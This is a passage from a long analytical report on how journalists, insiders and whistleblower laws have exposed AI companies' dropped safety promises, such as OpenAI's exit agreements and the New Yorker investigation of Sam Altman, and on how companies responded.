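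The Journal's story belongs with the disputes over testing. OpenAI had run a test, disliked the result and held the model back, which is what a careful company should do. The White House commitment to publish reports covers only released models, so it did not require OpenAI to publish anything about one it had shelved. Without the Journal, the public might not have learned of the result.

Seven disclosures are too few to support a general estimate of the press's share. They fall within eleven weeks, and five concern OpenAI. They are also not independent, because an attack as prominent as the one on Hugging Face would have led other developers to search their own records. The list doesn't include all of the year's incidents, and one or two more newspaper scoops would change the proportions considerably.

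The order of publication can also mislead. A company may disclose an incident because a reporter has already asked about it, and the company would then get credit in the table for a disclosure that the press had forced. The table also omits any incident that nobody has disclosed. Anthropic's July disclosure covered evaluations from as early as April, so the same table compiled in June would have omitted them.

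## How insiders reach reporters and how their claims are checked

Reporters learned about OpenAI's exit agreements and shortened tests from people inside the company, who took a risk by talking. The reporters then had to decide how far to believe them. The New Yorker's 2026 investigation of Altman is a good example of this process because its reporters, Farrow and Marantz, later explained in interviews how they worked.

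### From first contact to printed claim

Some insiders write to reporters, ideally through an encrypted app on a personal phone, because an employer can usually search its own computers and accounts. Reporters also seek out and write to people who have recently left a company. The reporter and source should agree on terms before the source says anything important. If they speak on the record, the reporter may print the source's words and name. On background, the reporter may print the information but describe the source only in general terms. Off the record, the reporter normally may not print the information, but can look for somebody else who will confirm it.

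The reporter then has to establish who the source is. Employment papers, a video call or a former colleague can confirm that the person worked at the company. Confirming that the job let them see what they describe is harder. A safety tester knows how many days the tests took, but may know only secondhand why the executives chose the launch date.

Documents are useful because they don't depend on anyone's memory. A reporter can compare a leaked contract with others from the same company, as Piper did, or show it to another person who received one. But a document can expose the source, since a company may log who opened a file or give each recipient a slightly different version. To protect the source, a reporter may quote only a few lines, which leaves readers with less to check.

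A second source helps only if that person learned the facts independently. Two employees who heard a story from the same colleague count as one source. The reporter also puts the specific claims to the company, which may provide a document that the source left out.

Editors generally decide whether a source can stay anonymous, and at least one of them normally learns the person's name. The Associated Press allows anonymity only when the material is information and not opinion, the reporter cannot get it otherwise, and the source is reliable and in a position to know. The way an article describes a source gives readers a clue to how that person knows. "A person with direct knowledge" should have seen or heard the events, while someone "familiar with the matter" may only have been told about them. Willison's *Deciphering clues in a news article to understand how it was reported* explains such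 conventions using a New York Times story about Altman's 2023 dismissal that relied almost entirely on anonymous sources.

### The investigation of Altman

Farrow and Marantz spent about eighteen months on their article and interviewed more than a hundred people. In The Verge's *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth*, Farrow said that at first people were very wary of letting the reporters quote them. By the end many were speaking openly, including Sue Yoon, a former OpenAI board member who let the magazine use her name. A long investigation gives sources time to change jobs or see that others are talking too.

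The reporters also obtained two sets of documents. The first was roughly seventy pages that Sutskever compiled in 2023, largely from Slack messages, to persuade OpenAI's other directors that Altman should not run the company. Mowshowitz notes that Sutskever was so afraid of Altman that he sent the pages as disappearing messages. The second was more than two hundred pages relating to Dario Amodei, including notes from his years at OpenAI, which he left in 2020 to found Anthropic.

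Neither set of documents contained a single decisive revelation. Marantz said in WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman's Trust Issues at OpenAI* that if Sutskever's memos had contained one, the public would have known about it long before. He and Farrow had to show a pattern of small deceptions, which is harder to verify than one large event. A fact-checker can confirm each incident and still not know whether the incidents are typical of Altman. The judgments gathered in a hundred interviews are also not all independent when, as Farrow said, people in the industry had been discussing Altman's honesty with one another for years. Sutskever and Amodei, who were never close friends, reached similar conclusions in writing several years apart, which is stronger evidence.

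The evidence for individual incidents varied. Among the best supported was the "countries plan", an early idea to raise money by playing governments, including those of China and Russia, against one another. The reporters had accounts from several participants and documents from the time. OpenAI said it was one of many ideas, and its president, Greg Brockman, said he had not been serious. But executives discussed the idea with at least one potential donor, so it was evidently more than a joke.

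Other claims depended on what people remembered of a conversation. Amodei said he discovered that OpenAI's deal with Microsoft let Microsoft block mergers, which he thought betrayed OpenAI's charter. He said Altman denied the provision was there until Amodei read it aloud and a colleague confirmed it. Altman told the magazine he did not remember this. The contract could prove that the provision existed, but not what Altman had said about it.

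In one case the written records conflict. Holden Karnofsky, then an OpenAI director, objected to the company's new for-profit structure. Notes from the time record that he voted against it and that a lawyer warned his dissent might prompt further investigation. The official minutes, which OpenAI gave the magazine, record an abstention. OpenAI also said several employees remembered him abstaining. Producing the minutes doesn't answer the allegation, which is that they are wrong, even though minutes are normally better evidence than someone's notes. The employees' recollections are a better reply, but readers cannot judge them because the employees are not named.

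The magazine's fact-checking gave Altman many chances to respond. He sat for six interviews, and Farrow counted more than a dozen conversations, including the final checks. The first closing meeting, where the team went over the wording sentence by sentence, lasted nearly eight hours. Farrow told The Verge that he had left out some material because Altman argued convincingly against it, or because it would have been sensational even if true. Daring Fireball's *Let Us Learn to Show Our Friendship for a Man* (2026) gave Altman credit for cooperating. His cooperation probably made the article more accurate, but readers have to trust the reporters about the material they dropped and about the memos, which the magazine did not publish in full. Vox, by contrast, had let readers inspect OpenAI's exit papers.

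### Altman's and OpenAI's answers

The New Yorker printed many of the replies in brackets right after the claims. Altman often said that he did not recall an event, or recalled it differently. When the Amodeis said he had accused them of plotting a coup and then denied saying so, he answered that he had accused them only of "political behavior". Such replies are hard to weigh because a busy executive could easily forget a conversation from six years earlier, but could also pretend to have forgotten it to avoid discussing it. A short reply in brackets also has less force than the vivid scene before it, and readers cannot tell whether the reporters meant to signal doubt.

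After Altman's return in 2023, the law firm WilmerHale investigated the events behind his dismissal. It gave its findings orally, and OpenAI published only a statement of about 800 words. Altman said he believed that every director who joined after his reinstatement had heard the briefing. A person with direct knowledge called this "an absolute, outright lie". Farrow later allowed that Altman might have been misinformed, which is fair because Altman had said only what he believed. The directors who joined later could probably settle the disagreement by saying whether anyone had briefed them.

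Altman responded to the broader accusation by telling the reporters that his behaviour came from wanting to please people and avoid conflict, and that it had caused more trouble earlier in his career. Farrow said he did not come away thinking Altman was a villain, and that Altman often seemed to believe what he was saying at the time.

Altman replied again after publication, in a blog post that TheWrap's *Sam Altman Responds to ‘Incendiary’ New Yorker Article and Molotov Cocktail Attack* quotes at length. He called the article "incendiary", said he was not proud of being conflict-averse or of how he had handled the old board, and apologised to people he had hurt. In the passages TheWrap quotes, he did not dispute any particular incident. He wrote the post after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at his house, and said he had earlier dismissed a suggestion that the article had put him in more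 danger. TheWrap reports no evidence that the article prompted the attack.

Some criticism came from outside OpenAI. Paul Graham, who co-founded the start-up investor Y Combinator, disputed the magazine's account of how Altman had left that firm. Mowshowitz thought Graham was denying something the article had not claimed. He found the article mostly fair, but thought it made some things look more suspicious than necessary and included others it could have left out.

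### What an insider risks

Farrow attributed the long silence around Altman to "a lot of cowardice". Many of the people who kept quiet were wealthy or famous, and he thought they had little to lose by talking. That judgment is harsh but arguable for a founder with their own company, and much less fair to an ordinary researcher, who could lose a job, a work visa or, under OpenAI's old exit agreements, vested equity.

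Even prominent people may come under pressure. According to The New Yorker, Josh Kushner, an investor and ally of Altman, called Mira Murati after she left OpenAI to start her own company and told her he was "concerned about" her "reputation". Kushner's representative said the account lacked full context, and Altman said he had not known about the call.

Dismissal is the most obvious risk. OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on its Superalignment team, in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information. He said the leak was a document about safety planning that he had shared with outside researchers for feedback. He also said the company had earlier warned him for sending the board a memo about weak security. OpenAI said the concerns he had raised internally did not lead to his departure. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI was enforcing an ordinary confidentiality rule or punishing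 a critic, and that uncertainty alone could discourage others from speaking.

Google fired Blake Lemoine, an engineer, in July 2022, weeks after he told The Washington Post that its LaMDA chatbot was sentient. Google said he had violated its data security policies. Most experts rejected his conclusion, although the conversations he published were real. Reporters can learn from his case that a genuine document from a sincere insider can still be poor evidence for the insider's claim.

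Benjamin De Kraker, an engineer at xAI, resigned in February 2025 after what he described as an ultimatum to delete a public post ranking the company's unreleased model or lose his job. He had not disclosed a safety failure, but a company that objects to a ranking is unlikely to welcome a report of a skipped test. The same month, Meta confirmed that it had dismissed roughly twenty employees after an internal leak investigation that covered the whole company, not only its AI staff. Large employers can search work messages and file-access records, so an insider who was one of only five people at a meeting may be easy to identify even if the reporter never names them.

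Companies can also sue. Almost every AI researcher signs a confidentiality agreement, and details of how a company trains its models may be trade secrets. In August 2025, xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, whom it accused of taking secrets before a move to OpenAI. That case involved a competitor, not the press, but a company could bring a similar claim against someone who gave a reporter a technical document. An insider can lower the risk by describing only the conduct at issue and leaving out technical details that the public doesn't need.

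### What the law protects

On 4 June 2024, a few weeks after Piper's articles about the exit agreements, thirteen current and former AI company employees published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven had worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including all four who were still at OpenAI. The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were inadequate because those laws mostly cover illegal conduct, and many of the dangers that worried them were not yet regulated.

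The signatories asked companies to stop punishing criticism about risks, and to set up an anonymous channel to the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. They accepted that employees should use such a channel first if one existed, but asked companies not to retaliate against anyone who made risk-related information public if it failed. This request would have covered disclosure to a reporter, but it gave nobody a legal right.

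California adopted a narrower version in SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It bars developers of frontier models from retaliating against certain employees who disclose information, or using contracts to stop them from doing so. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has violated the act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. Large developers must also provide a channel for anonymous internal reports.

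SB 53 protects only employees whose work involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. It protects them when they go to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the same kind of responsibilities who can investigate or correct the problem, but not when they go to a reporter. If a safety tester at a large developer learned today that the company had skipped a test its published framework required, SB 53 would probably protect a report to the attorney general, because the act requires such developers to follow their frameworks. The researchers who told Fortune about OpenAI's missing compute would have had a weaker claim to protection even if they had gone to the attorney general, since the 20% pledge was not part of a safety framework.

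Congress has not passed an equivalent law. Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) on 15 May 2025, and the Senate referred it to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions. Grassley's office later said that 22 groups, including the National Whistleblower Center, had written to the committee's chairman in support. Legisletter's *S. 1792* listed no action after the referral in June 2026. The bill would forbid employers to retaliate against people who report AI security vulnerabilities or violations. In *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, his office said the bill aims to protect disclosures to the federal government, including Congress. The bill also covers reports to managers, but not disclosures to the press.

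Farrow told The Verge in April 2026 that no federal statute protected AI employees who disclose safety concerns, and he suggested copying the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which protects people who report fraud at publicly traded companies. But that law probably wouldn't have helped his own sources, because in 2011 the federal appeals court whose territory includes California ruled that it does not protect disclosures to the media. The case involved two auditors whom Boeing dismissed after they spoke to a Seattle newspaper. Federal labour law does protect many employees who talk to reporters about pay or working conditions, but warnings about a dangerous model usually concern neither subject.

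| Law | Who can use it | Protected recipients | Disclosure to the press |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | Employees who deal with the risk of critical safety incidents | State attorney general, federal authorities, managers, certain colleagues | Not protected |
| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | Employees who report suspected violations of law | Government agencies, managers, colleagues who can investigate | Not protected |
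| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, not passed | Current and former AI workers | Federal authorities, Congress, managers | Would not be protected |
| Defend Trade Secrets Act, federal | People who disclose a trade secret in confidence to report a suspected violation of law | Government officials, lawyers | Not protected |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Workers who report breaches of the EU laws it covers | Employers, authorities | Protected under certain conditions |
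| Public Interest Disclosure Act, United Kingdom | Workers | Employers, regulators | Protected under strict conditions |

Neither the European directive nor British law offers much protection to someone employed in San Francisco. The directive protects a person who goes public after official channels have failed to act, or who has reasonable grounds to believe the public is in imminent danger. In Britain, a worker who goes to the press is protected only if, among other conditions, they are not acting for personal gain.

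Several nonprofits help insiders decide what to do. The AI Whistleblower Initiative runs Third Opinion, a service that lets insiders anonymously ask independent experts questions without revealing confidential information. The experts might say that a worrying test result is normal, or that it justifies going to a regulator. The Signals Network offers whistleblowers legal and other support, and the law professor Lawrence Lessig represented the "Right to Warn" group without charge. This help makes mistakes less likely, but it cannot give a disclosure legal protection it otherwise lacks.

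### Who talks, and about whom

Insiders who cannot safely speak while employed often wait until they have left, and in AI they frequently work for a competitor by then. Amodei runs Anthropic, and Sutskever and Murati founded their own companies. According to Fortune (2025), Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI* reports that Amodei and his sister Daniela described Altman's tactics as "gaslighting" and "psychological abuse". Karnofsky, whose vote is in dispute, is Amodei's brother-in-law and has worked on Anthropic's safety policy. These people were close enough to know what happened, but they have reasons to want OpenAI to look bad.

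Reporters can partly correct for a rival's bias by looking for records from before the rivalry began. Amodei's notes from his time at OpenAI are more persuasive than a complaint he might make now, because he wrote them before Anthropic existed. They still give only his side of the dispute, and whoever released them may have timed the release deliberately.

Farrow found that rivals could also make a false story seem well supported. Government officials, investors and competitors called him nearly a dozen times with damaging claims about Altman's private life. He traced some of the material to dossiers from Elon Musk's intermediaries, some of whom Musk had paid. Many people in the industry repeated the claims as common knowledge, but after months of work Farrow found no evidence for them. Musk declined an interview, but the magazine checked its account with his intermediaries.

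Two accurate reports can rely on the same sources. Sutskever's remark that Altman should not have his "finger on the button" appeared in The New Yorker, but Hao had already reported it in The Atlantic in 2025. According to Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?*, her article drew on interviews with more than ninety current and former employees, and Sutskever had made the remark to three board members. If both magazines learned of it from the same board members, the second report adds little corroboration.

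The memos have a similar weakness. Sutskever testified in Musk's lawsuit in October 2025 that most of the screenshots in them came from Murati, and that he did not check some of the claims with the people involved. An interview with Murati therefore could not independently confirm a claim that Sutskever had taken from her. Reporters can check for this by asking sources how they know something, but sources who have forgotten where they first heard it cannot answer reliably.

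The number of people leaving a company also affects how much scrutiny it gets. OpenAI has had many prominent departures, and by May 2024, Goldman (2024) had described insiders who quit and accused the company of abandoning its principles. Each departure gives reporters another person who may be willing to talk. A company that keeps its staff, or whose former staff stay loyal or afraid, will be the subject of fewer stories even if it behaves just as badly. Ranking companies by the number of damaging articles about them would therefore be a mistake.

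A source with a grievance, like the Superalignment researchers, may still know the facts. Reporters usually check such a source's claims by separating what the source saw from what they inferred, and then asking a colleague who had no quarrel with the company. The representative of OpenAI's testing team who spoke to the Post was valuable because he defended the tests but still confirmed that they had taken a week. Such people are hard to find, since satisfied employees have little reason to risk talking to a reporter.

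Selectively leaked documents are harder to correct for. A source can hand over an alarming message and omit the reply that resolved the problem. The reporter can ask for the whole exchange, approach other people who were on it and ask the company for what is missing. But the company may refuse or have nothing to supply. WilmerHale delivered its findings about Altman orally, so a director who wanted to leak them would have had no written report to give a reporter.

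## What companies and governments did after publication

A company can carry on as before after an accurate report that it has dropped a voluntary commitment. OpenAI withdrew its exit agreements within a week of Vox's first article, but it never restored its ban on military uses. Companies may reverse decisions that are embarrassing and cost little to undo, and keep those that make them money. The cases fit this hypothesis fairly well, but there are too few to prove much.

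### The exit agreements reach Washington

Before anyone in Washington acted, OpenAI had told most of its former employees that they were free to criticise it, so political pressure cannot explain that decision, though it may explain some of what came later. In June 2024 OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which has rules against agreements that discourage people from taking concerns to regulators. On 1 July their representatives wrote to the SEC's chair, Gary Gensler, asking for quick enforcement. They wrote on behalf of "one or more anonymous and confidential" people, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*.

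The Washington Post's *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say* first reported the letter, which the paper had obtained from Senator Chuck Grassley's office. The whistleblowers' lawyer, Stephen Kohn, said the SEC had responded to the complaint, but the Post could not determine whether the agency had opened an investigation. The complaint shows that at least one insider believed OpenAI had broken the law, but it does not establish that OpenAI did so.

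The complaint was also narrower than Piper's story. She had written about people who could not criticise OpenAI in public. The SEC's rules concern reports to regulators, so the whistleblowers had to focus on restrictions on those reports to interest the agency.

Nine days after the Post's article, the five senators who asked about the compute pledge sent Altman their letter, which contained twelve questions. Its footnotes, which Senator Brian Schatz's office published, cited Vox, Fortune, the Post and The New York Times. The senators asked OpenAI to remove any terms it could use to stop critics from selling equity in tender offers, a gap Piper had pointed out in May. Kwon replied that the company had never cancelled anyone's vested equity, which did not answer the question about tender offers. He also confirmed, as Bloomberg reported, that OpenAI would not enforce non-disparagement agreements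 unless they were mutual.

In their letter, the senators had also asked whether OpenAI would let US government agencies test its next foundation model before release. Altman wrote on X that the company had been working on such an agreement with the US AI Safety Institute. His wording suggests the talks were already under way, so the letter may only have prompted him to announce them.

On 1 August Grassley (2024) asked for copies of the revised agreements, a list of any SEC investigations since 2023, and the number of times employees had asked OpenAI for permission to give information to federal authorities. These were better questions than most of the five senators' because OpenAI could not answer them with a general statement about safety. Senator Warren and Representative Trahan also wrote to Altman, citing the Times' reporting on the insiders' warnings and his written testimony to the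 Senate. But a letter from a member of Congress does not compel a company to answer, and OpenAI had already replied to one without addressing the hardest question.

### A published whistleblowing policy

In October 2024 OpenAI published its internal policy for employees who want to report a problem. The AI Whistleblower Initiative's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) says OpenAI was the first frontier AI company to do so. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) partly credits the press, saying that OpenAI published the policy only after media reports revealed its restrictive non-disparagement clauses. That order is correct, but the clauses were in the exit agreements, not in this policy.

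It is harder to show that the reports caused OpenAI to publish the policy. OpenAI's own account (2026) does not mention the press, and it dates the company's anonymous reporting line to April 2024, the month before the Vox articles. Altman had also said that the company began fixing its exit papers at about that time. OpenAI may therefore have begun these changes on its own. But it could have run a hotline without publishing anything, and it did not publish the policy until three months after the senators had asked how employees could raise concerns. The press and Congress probably led OpenAI to publish the policy sooner than it otherwise would have, though doing so required little of the company.

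The first version of OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024) was only three pages long. Its section on AI safety covered violations of laws, regulations or company policies. An employee who thought a week of testing was too short would have struggled to fit the complaint into that category if no rule required more.

OpenAI replaced its whistleblowing policy in January 2026 with a thirteen-page version that lists gaps in red-teaming as an example of a safety concern and commits the company to acknowledging reports within two business days. AIWI had sent OpenAI a critique of the old policy, and judged that the new one at least partly addressed eight of its thirteen recommendations. OpenAI said it was already rewriting the policy when the critique arrived. California's SB 53, which includes rules on anonymous reporting, took effect the same month, and the new policy links to the state attorney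 general's page for whistleblowers. The law better explains the new version than do newspaper stories from twenty months earlier.

AIWI still found no appeals process and could not tell whether employees could enforce the company's promises not to retaliate when no statute backed those promises. In 2026 the Future of Life Institute reported that its reviewers thought OpenAI's record with whistleblowers did not match its policy.

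Of the nine companies in the 2026 Index, only OpenAI and Anthropic had published a whistleblowing policy. Publishing an existing policy costs almost nothing, but that was evidently not enough to persuade most companies, none of which had been through a scandal like OpenAI's. AIWI's campaign for companies to publish their policies had more than 35 signatories. One company, which The Information does not name, responded to the campaign with a cease-and-desist letter.

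### Promises that companies did not restore

OpenAI responded to The Intercept's article about military uses with an explanation but did not change course. Between 2024 and 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all reversed earlier bans on military applications and joined xAI and Mistral in seeking defence partnerships. Some limits remained, and Anthropic gave up a Pentagon contract because it would not allow unrestricted use of its model.

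There was also little political pressure to bring the ban back, and publicity has little effect when the people with power over a company approve of what a reporter has exposed. The five senators' letter mentioned OpenAI's work with defence agencies only as a reason for the company to keep its systems secure.

OpenAI had already disbanded the Superalignment team when Fortune reported that the team had not received the compute it was promised. OpenAI could still have published a schedule for the remaining compute or given the work to a new team with a guaranteed share. Instead, it told the senators that it was upholding the pledge, under a broader definition of what counted toward it.

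Anthropic did not reverse its decision to drop its pledge to pause after the press covered it. In the 2026 Index, the institute found that all four leading American developers had weakened or voided similar pledges. Its reviewers noted that OpenAI's revised framework lets the company adjust its requirements in response to competitors, and that Google DeepMind had in effect voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its own framework. These are the judgments of a panel that wants stricter commitments, but Anthropic and OpenAI have both stated in writing that their commitments depend on what competitors do.

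The institute urged Anthropic to reverse the change but gave the company the same overall grade as in the previous edition. The grade averages so many indicators that dropping one promise, even a well-known one, may not change it.

### Testing the hypothesis

The table puts nine cases side by side. No company has published what it would have cost to comply, so the costs are estimates.

| Case and type of finding | Cost of complying | Speed of response | Lasting change |
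|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's exit agreements (leaked contracts) | Low | Six days | Terms withdrawn, except mutual ones |
| Anthropic's severance agreements (insiders' posts) | Low | Days | Terms withdrawn |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro's missing report (public omission) | Low | A week after Fortune's article | Report published, but Google defended the delay |
| GPT-4.1's missing report (public omission) | Low | OpenAI said none was needed | None |
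| GPT-4o's one-week tests (insider accounts) | High, because launches would slip | Immediate assurance of more time | None visible, with shorter tests reported nine months later |
| OpenAI's military ban (compared texts) | High, in lost contracts | Explanation within days | None |
| OpenAI's compute pledge (insider accounts) | High, in scarce chips | Ten weeks, to the senators | None known |
| Anthropic's ASL-4 promise (compared texts) | Medium, because a definition could restrict later models | Immediate defence | Promise not restored, but later changes easier to follow |
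| Anthropic's pledge to pause (announced change) | High, in lost ground to competitors | Explained the same day | Promise not restored |

Both clear reversals were cheap for the companies, and no company restored an expensive promise. GPT-4.1 doesn't fit this pattern neatly, because OpenAI could have published a short report for very little money but did not. It may not have been embarrassed enough, since the story was technical and many readers would accept the company's defence. The story about the exit agreements was far simpler, because it involved a rich company threatening to take people's savings.

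This evidence is weak. If the two reversals had fallen at random among the nine cases, both would have landed among the four easy ones one time in six. If Google's late report counts as a third reversal, the chance that all three would land there falls to about one in twenty, so whether the result looks like luck depends on how one case is labeled. Both figures overstate the evidence because they treat the cases as independent, although Anthropic says it began removing its terms shortly after the Vox articles. Knowing that a company kept a promise can also make the promise seem easy.

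OpenAI may have retreated quickly on exit agreements for at least two other reasons. The terms were legally doubtful, so its lawyers may have wanted to drop them before a regulator or court got involved. The terms also hurt people who worked at OpenAI or had just left. Current staff could see that they would face the same terms, and every competitor wanted their skills, which gave them leverage that the public lacks when OpenAI shortens a test.

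All nine cases became public, and most concern OpenAI or Anthropic. If a company quietly restored a promise because a reporter asked about it, the case might never have been published or included in the table. Such omissions would make publicity look less effective than it is.

### Research on the press as a monitor

Economists have studied larger samples, mostly of frauds and other offences where an agency or court became involved. In *The Press as a Watchdog for Accounting Fraud*, Miller (2006) searched press archives for cases of accounting fraud that the SEC had acted on, to see whether a journalist had reported the fraud first. According to the Columbia Journalism Review's *How often does the press beat the SEC to accounting fraud stories?* (2007), the press was ahead of both the company and the SEC in 75 of 263 cases (29%) between 1987 and 2002. In most of those 75, reporters were passing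 on what analysts or lawsuits had already alleged. Reporters broke the story through their own analysis in just over 10% of all 263 cases.

Share prices fell by an average of 12.6% when a journalist reported new information, and hardly moved when the article repeated public allegations. This suggests that original reporting, such as obtaining OpenAI's contracts, has more effect than summarising the news the next day. But OpenAI and Anthropic were privately owned when these stories appeared, so they had no publicly traded shares that could fall in response. Investors might also not mind a broken safety promise, since a company that cuts its testing time can start selling the model sooner.

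Miller could identify his cases because the SEC had acted on each one. No agency issues findings on voluntary commitments, so a researcher repeating the study for AI would have to decide which promises companies had broken before asking who noticed first. Miller's study also cannot show how many frauds everyone missed or how often reporters accused innocent companies.

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales 2009, published in the Journal of Finance in 2010) examines who first brought to light 216 alleged frauds at American companies between 1996 and 2004. The researchers drew these cases from shareholder lawsuits against companies with at least $750 million in assets, excluding weak suits, and read roughly 800 articles about each case. Employees detected 17% of the frauds, the media 13%, auditors 10% and the SEC 7%. When the researchers weighted the cases by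 the size of the fines and settlements, the media's share rose to 24%, because journalists were more active in the biggest frauds.

They credited the media only when an article cited no source for its information, not even an anonymous one. By that rule, Fortune's article about OpenAI's compute would count as a detection by employees, while The Intercept's article about the military ban would count as a detection by the media. The 13% is therefore a poor measure of how much reporters matter when an insider needs somebody to check and publish a claim.

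The findings about who detects fraud should transfer to voluntary promises better than those about punishment, because an employee can see a skipped test whether or not the law requires it. But AI employees have weaker financial incentives to report what they see. In health care, where whistleblowers can often claim part of the money the government recovers, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. An AI researcher who reveals a broken promise has no recovered money to claim, and under OpenAI's old terms could have lost a great deal of money. Of the employees Dyck and colleagues could name, 82% said the company had fired them, forced them out or significantly changed their jobs.

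Neither study tests whether press scrutiny makes companies behave better. *When the local newspaper leaves town*, by Heese, Pérez-Cavazos and Peter, tests this by examining what happened when scrutiny disappeared. It uses 26,450 violations at 10,647 workplaces belonging to 1,383 public companies, and compares workplaces in areas where a newspaper closed with workplaces elsewhere, before and after the closure. In the three years after a closure, violations rose by 1.1% and penalties by 15.2%.

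Local economic decline might both close a town's newspaper and lead to badly run factories, so Heese and colleagues checked for this in several ways. The increase in misconduct was concentrated among larger or more heavily covered companies, although smaller ones in the same county faced the same local economy. It was also concentrated in counties that had only one newspaper to lose. The result was similar for closures connected to the arrival of Craigslist, a website that took classified advertising from newspapers but had no obvious way of making factories less safe. Li, Peng and Zhang, in *When Spotlights Fade*, studied about 950,000 financial advisers and also found more misconduct after local newspapers closed.

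This is the best evidence that reporters deter misconduct, but it covers only violations that a federal agency detected and penalised. Factory managers may fear the local paper mainly because inspectors read it. *Does Media Coverage Cause Meritorious Shareholder Litigation?* (2021) examined companies suspected of backdating stock options, which means pretending to have granted them on an earlier, more profitable date. Companies that The Wall Street Journal had named were more likely to be sued than unnamed companies whose option grants looked equally suspicious. Lawyers seem to have used the newspaper's coverage to choose whom to sue. It is hard to sue a company merely for dropping a voluntary safety commitment, so stories about dropped commitments usually don't lead to legal action.

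Research on executive pay may be a closer match, because high pay, like a dropped promise, is usually legal. Heese and colleagues cite a 2008 study by Core and others, which found that companies did not change their executives' pay in response to press coverage. They also cite a 2008 study by Dyck and others, which found that Russian companies improved their governance after critical articles in the British and American press, partly because of pressure on regulators. Together these studies suggest that embarrassment works best when it prompts action by someone who can penalize the company.

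On this evidence, reporting on safety frameworks should have more effect in places like California, where an official could now act on the story.

### Whether exposure discourages promises

If reporters catch companies breaking precise promises, companies may learn to make vague ones, or none. A company that had read Fortune's article might decide never again to attach a number like 20% to a safety pledge. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments be clearly defined and publicly verifiable, but those are the promises that would be most dangerous for a company to break.

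Exposure may discourage promises from companies that mean to keep them but don't know how much they will lose by doing so. That matters more than losing promises that companies never meant to keep. Suppose a company gains 10 units of goodwill from making a promise. It will usually lose 5 by keeping it, but there is a one-in-five chance that competitors race ahead and the loss rises to 100. If the company breaks the promise and a reporter finds out, it loses 100.

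With a 10% chance of exposure, breaking the promise costs the company 10 on average. It would therefore keep the promise in normal times and break it in the bad case, at an expected cost of 6 (four-fifths of 5 plus a fifth of 10). That is less than the goodwill is worth, so the company makes the promise. If better reporting raises the chance of exposure to 50%, breaking the promise costs 50 on average and the expected cost of making it rises to 14. That is more than the goodwill is worth, so the company does not make the promise, and the public loses a commitment that would have been kept four times out of five.

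The company can also solve its problem by making a promise that applies only while competitors do the same. Anthropic's 2026 policy takes roughly this form. A company that makes such a promise is more honest about what it will do under pressure, but the public gets the least protection when competition is most intense. Newer statements include the same conditions. By mid-2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind had all expressed support for the option of a pause, but the Future of Life Institute points out that each wanted companies in several countries to stop at the same time. None had defined what would trigger the pause or who would decide when to end it.

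Press exposure probably did not cause this. Anthropic's stated reasons for changing its policy would have mattered even if no reporter had written about the company. Some promises have also become more detailed since the scandals. OpenAI's whistleblowing policy more than quadrupled in length, and the institute found that five companies had published fuller safety frameworks as deadlines approached under American and European laws that require such documents.

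A fair test would compare the wording of promises before and after a damaging story, both at companies that reporters had exposed and at similar companies they had not. This would be difficult because reporters concentrate on the most prominent developers, which also face the strongest competition. Companies that publish little are also hard to include. DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud have no published safety framework, so reporters have no thresholds or pause clause to compare with their conduct. The institute still graded both companies on safety frameworks, giving DeepSeek an F and Alibaba Cloud a D-.

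## How newsrooms and dedicated trackers compare

People who run scorecards rely on reporters for evidence that companies would never publish, and reporters get stories from scorecards and watchdog groups. Neither could easily replace the other, because newsrooms rarely check whether a company kept an old promise, and trackers seldom have inside sources.

### What the AI Safety Index takes from the press

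The Future of Life Institute collected evidence on nine companies for the Summer 2026 edition of its AI Safety Index until 3 June. It sorted the evidence under 37 indicators in six domains and sent each company a survey of 35 questions. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai (the Chinese company formerly called Zhipu) replied. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not, though xAI had answered for the previous edition.

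The seven reviewers then graded companies from A to F on the domains they knew about, weighting the indicators as they saw fit. The institute averaged their grades for each domain, then averaged the domain grades to get the overall grade. It keeps the individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't see how much the reviewers disagreed.

The institute preferred companies' own documents to news reports as evidence wherever possible, but it credited investigative journalism with "surfacing practices that companies have not publicly disclosed". Wang and colleagues had excluded press reports from their scoring.

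The Index cites much more journalism for some indicators than for others. The grading sheet for "Reporting Culture & Whistleblowing Track Record", which covers how companies treat staff who raise concerns, has eleven citations, all to the general or trade press. "Risk Treatment", which covers the safeguards in companies' safety frameworks, has no news citations, only citations to the frameworks, relevant laws and standards, and the texts of voluntary commitments. This difference is to be expected, since a company publishes its safety framework but is unlikely to publish an account of how it punished a critic.

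Only three of the eleven articles concern AI systems. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed an executive who opposed a planned erotica feature in ChatGPT, though the company cited sexual discrimination as the reason. The Guardian covered a DeepMind engineer's claim, which Google disputes, that the company had sacked him for protesting against its military work. Business Insider obtained documents about an xAI project that asked employees to record their faces to train its chatbot. The other eight articles cover matters such as Meta's dispute over a former employee's memoir and a sexual assault allegation at Alibaba in 2021. They give some idea of how a company treats complaints but are a poor guide to what would happen to a safety tester.

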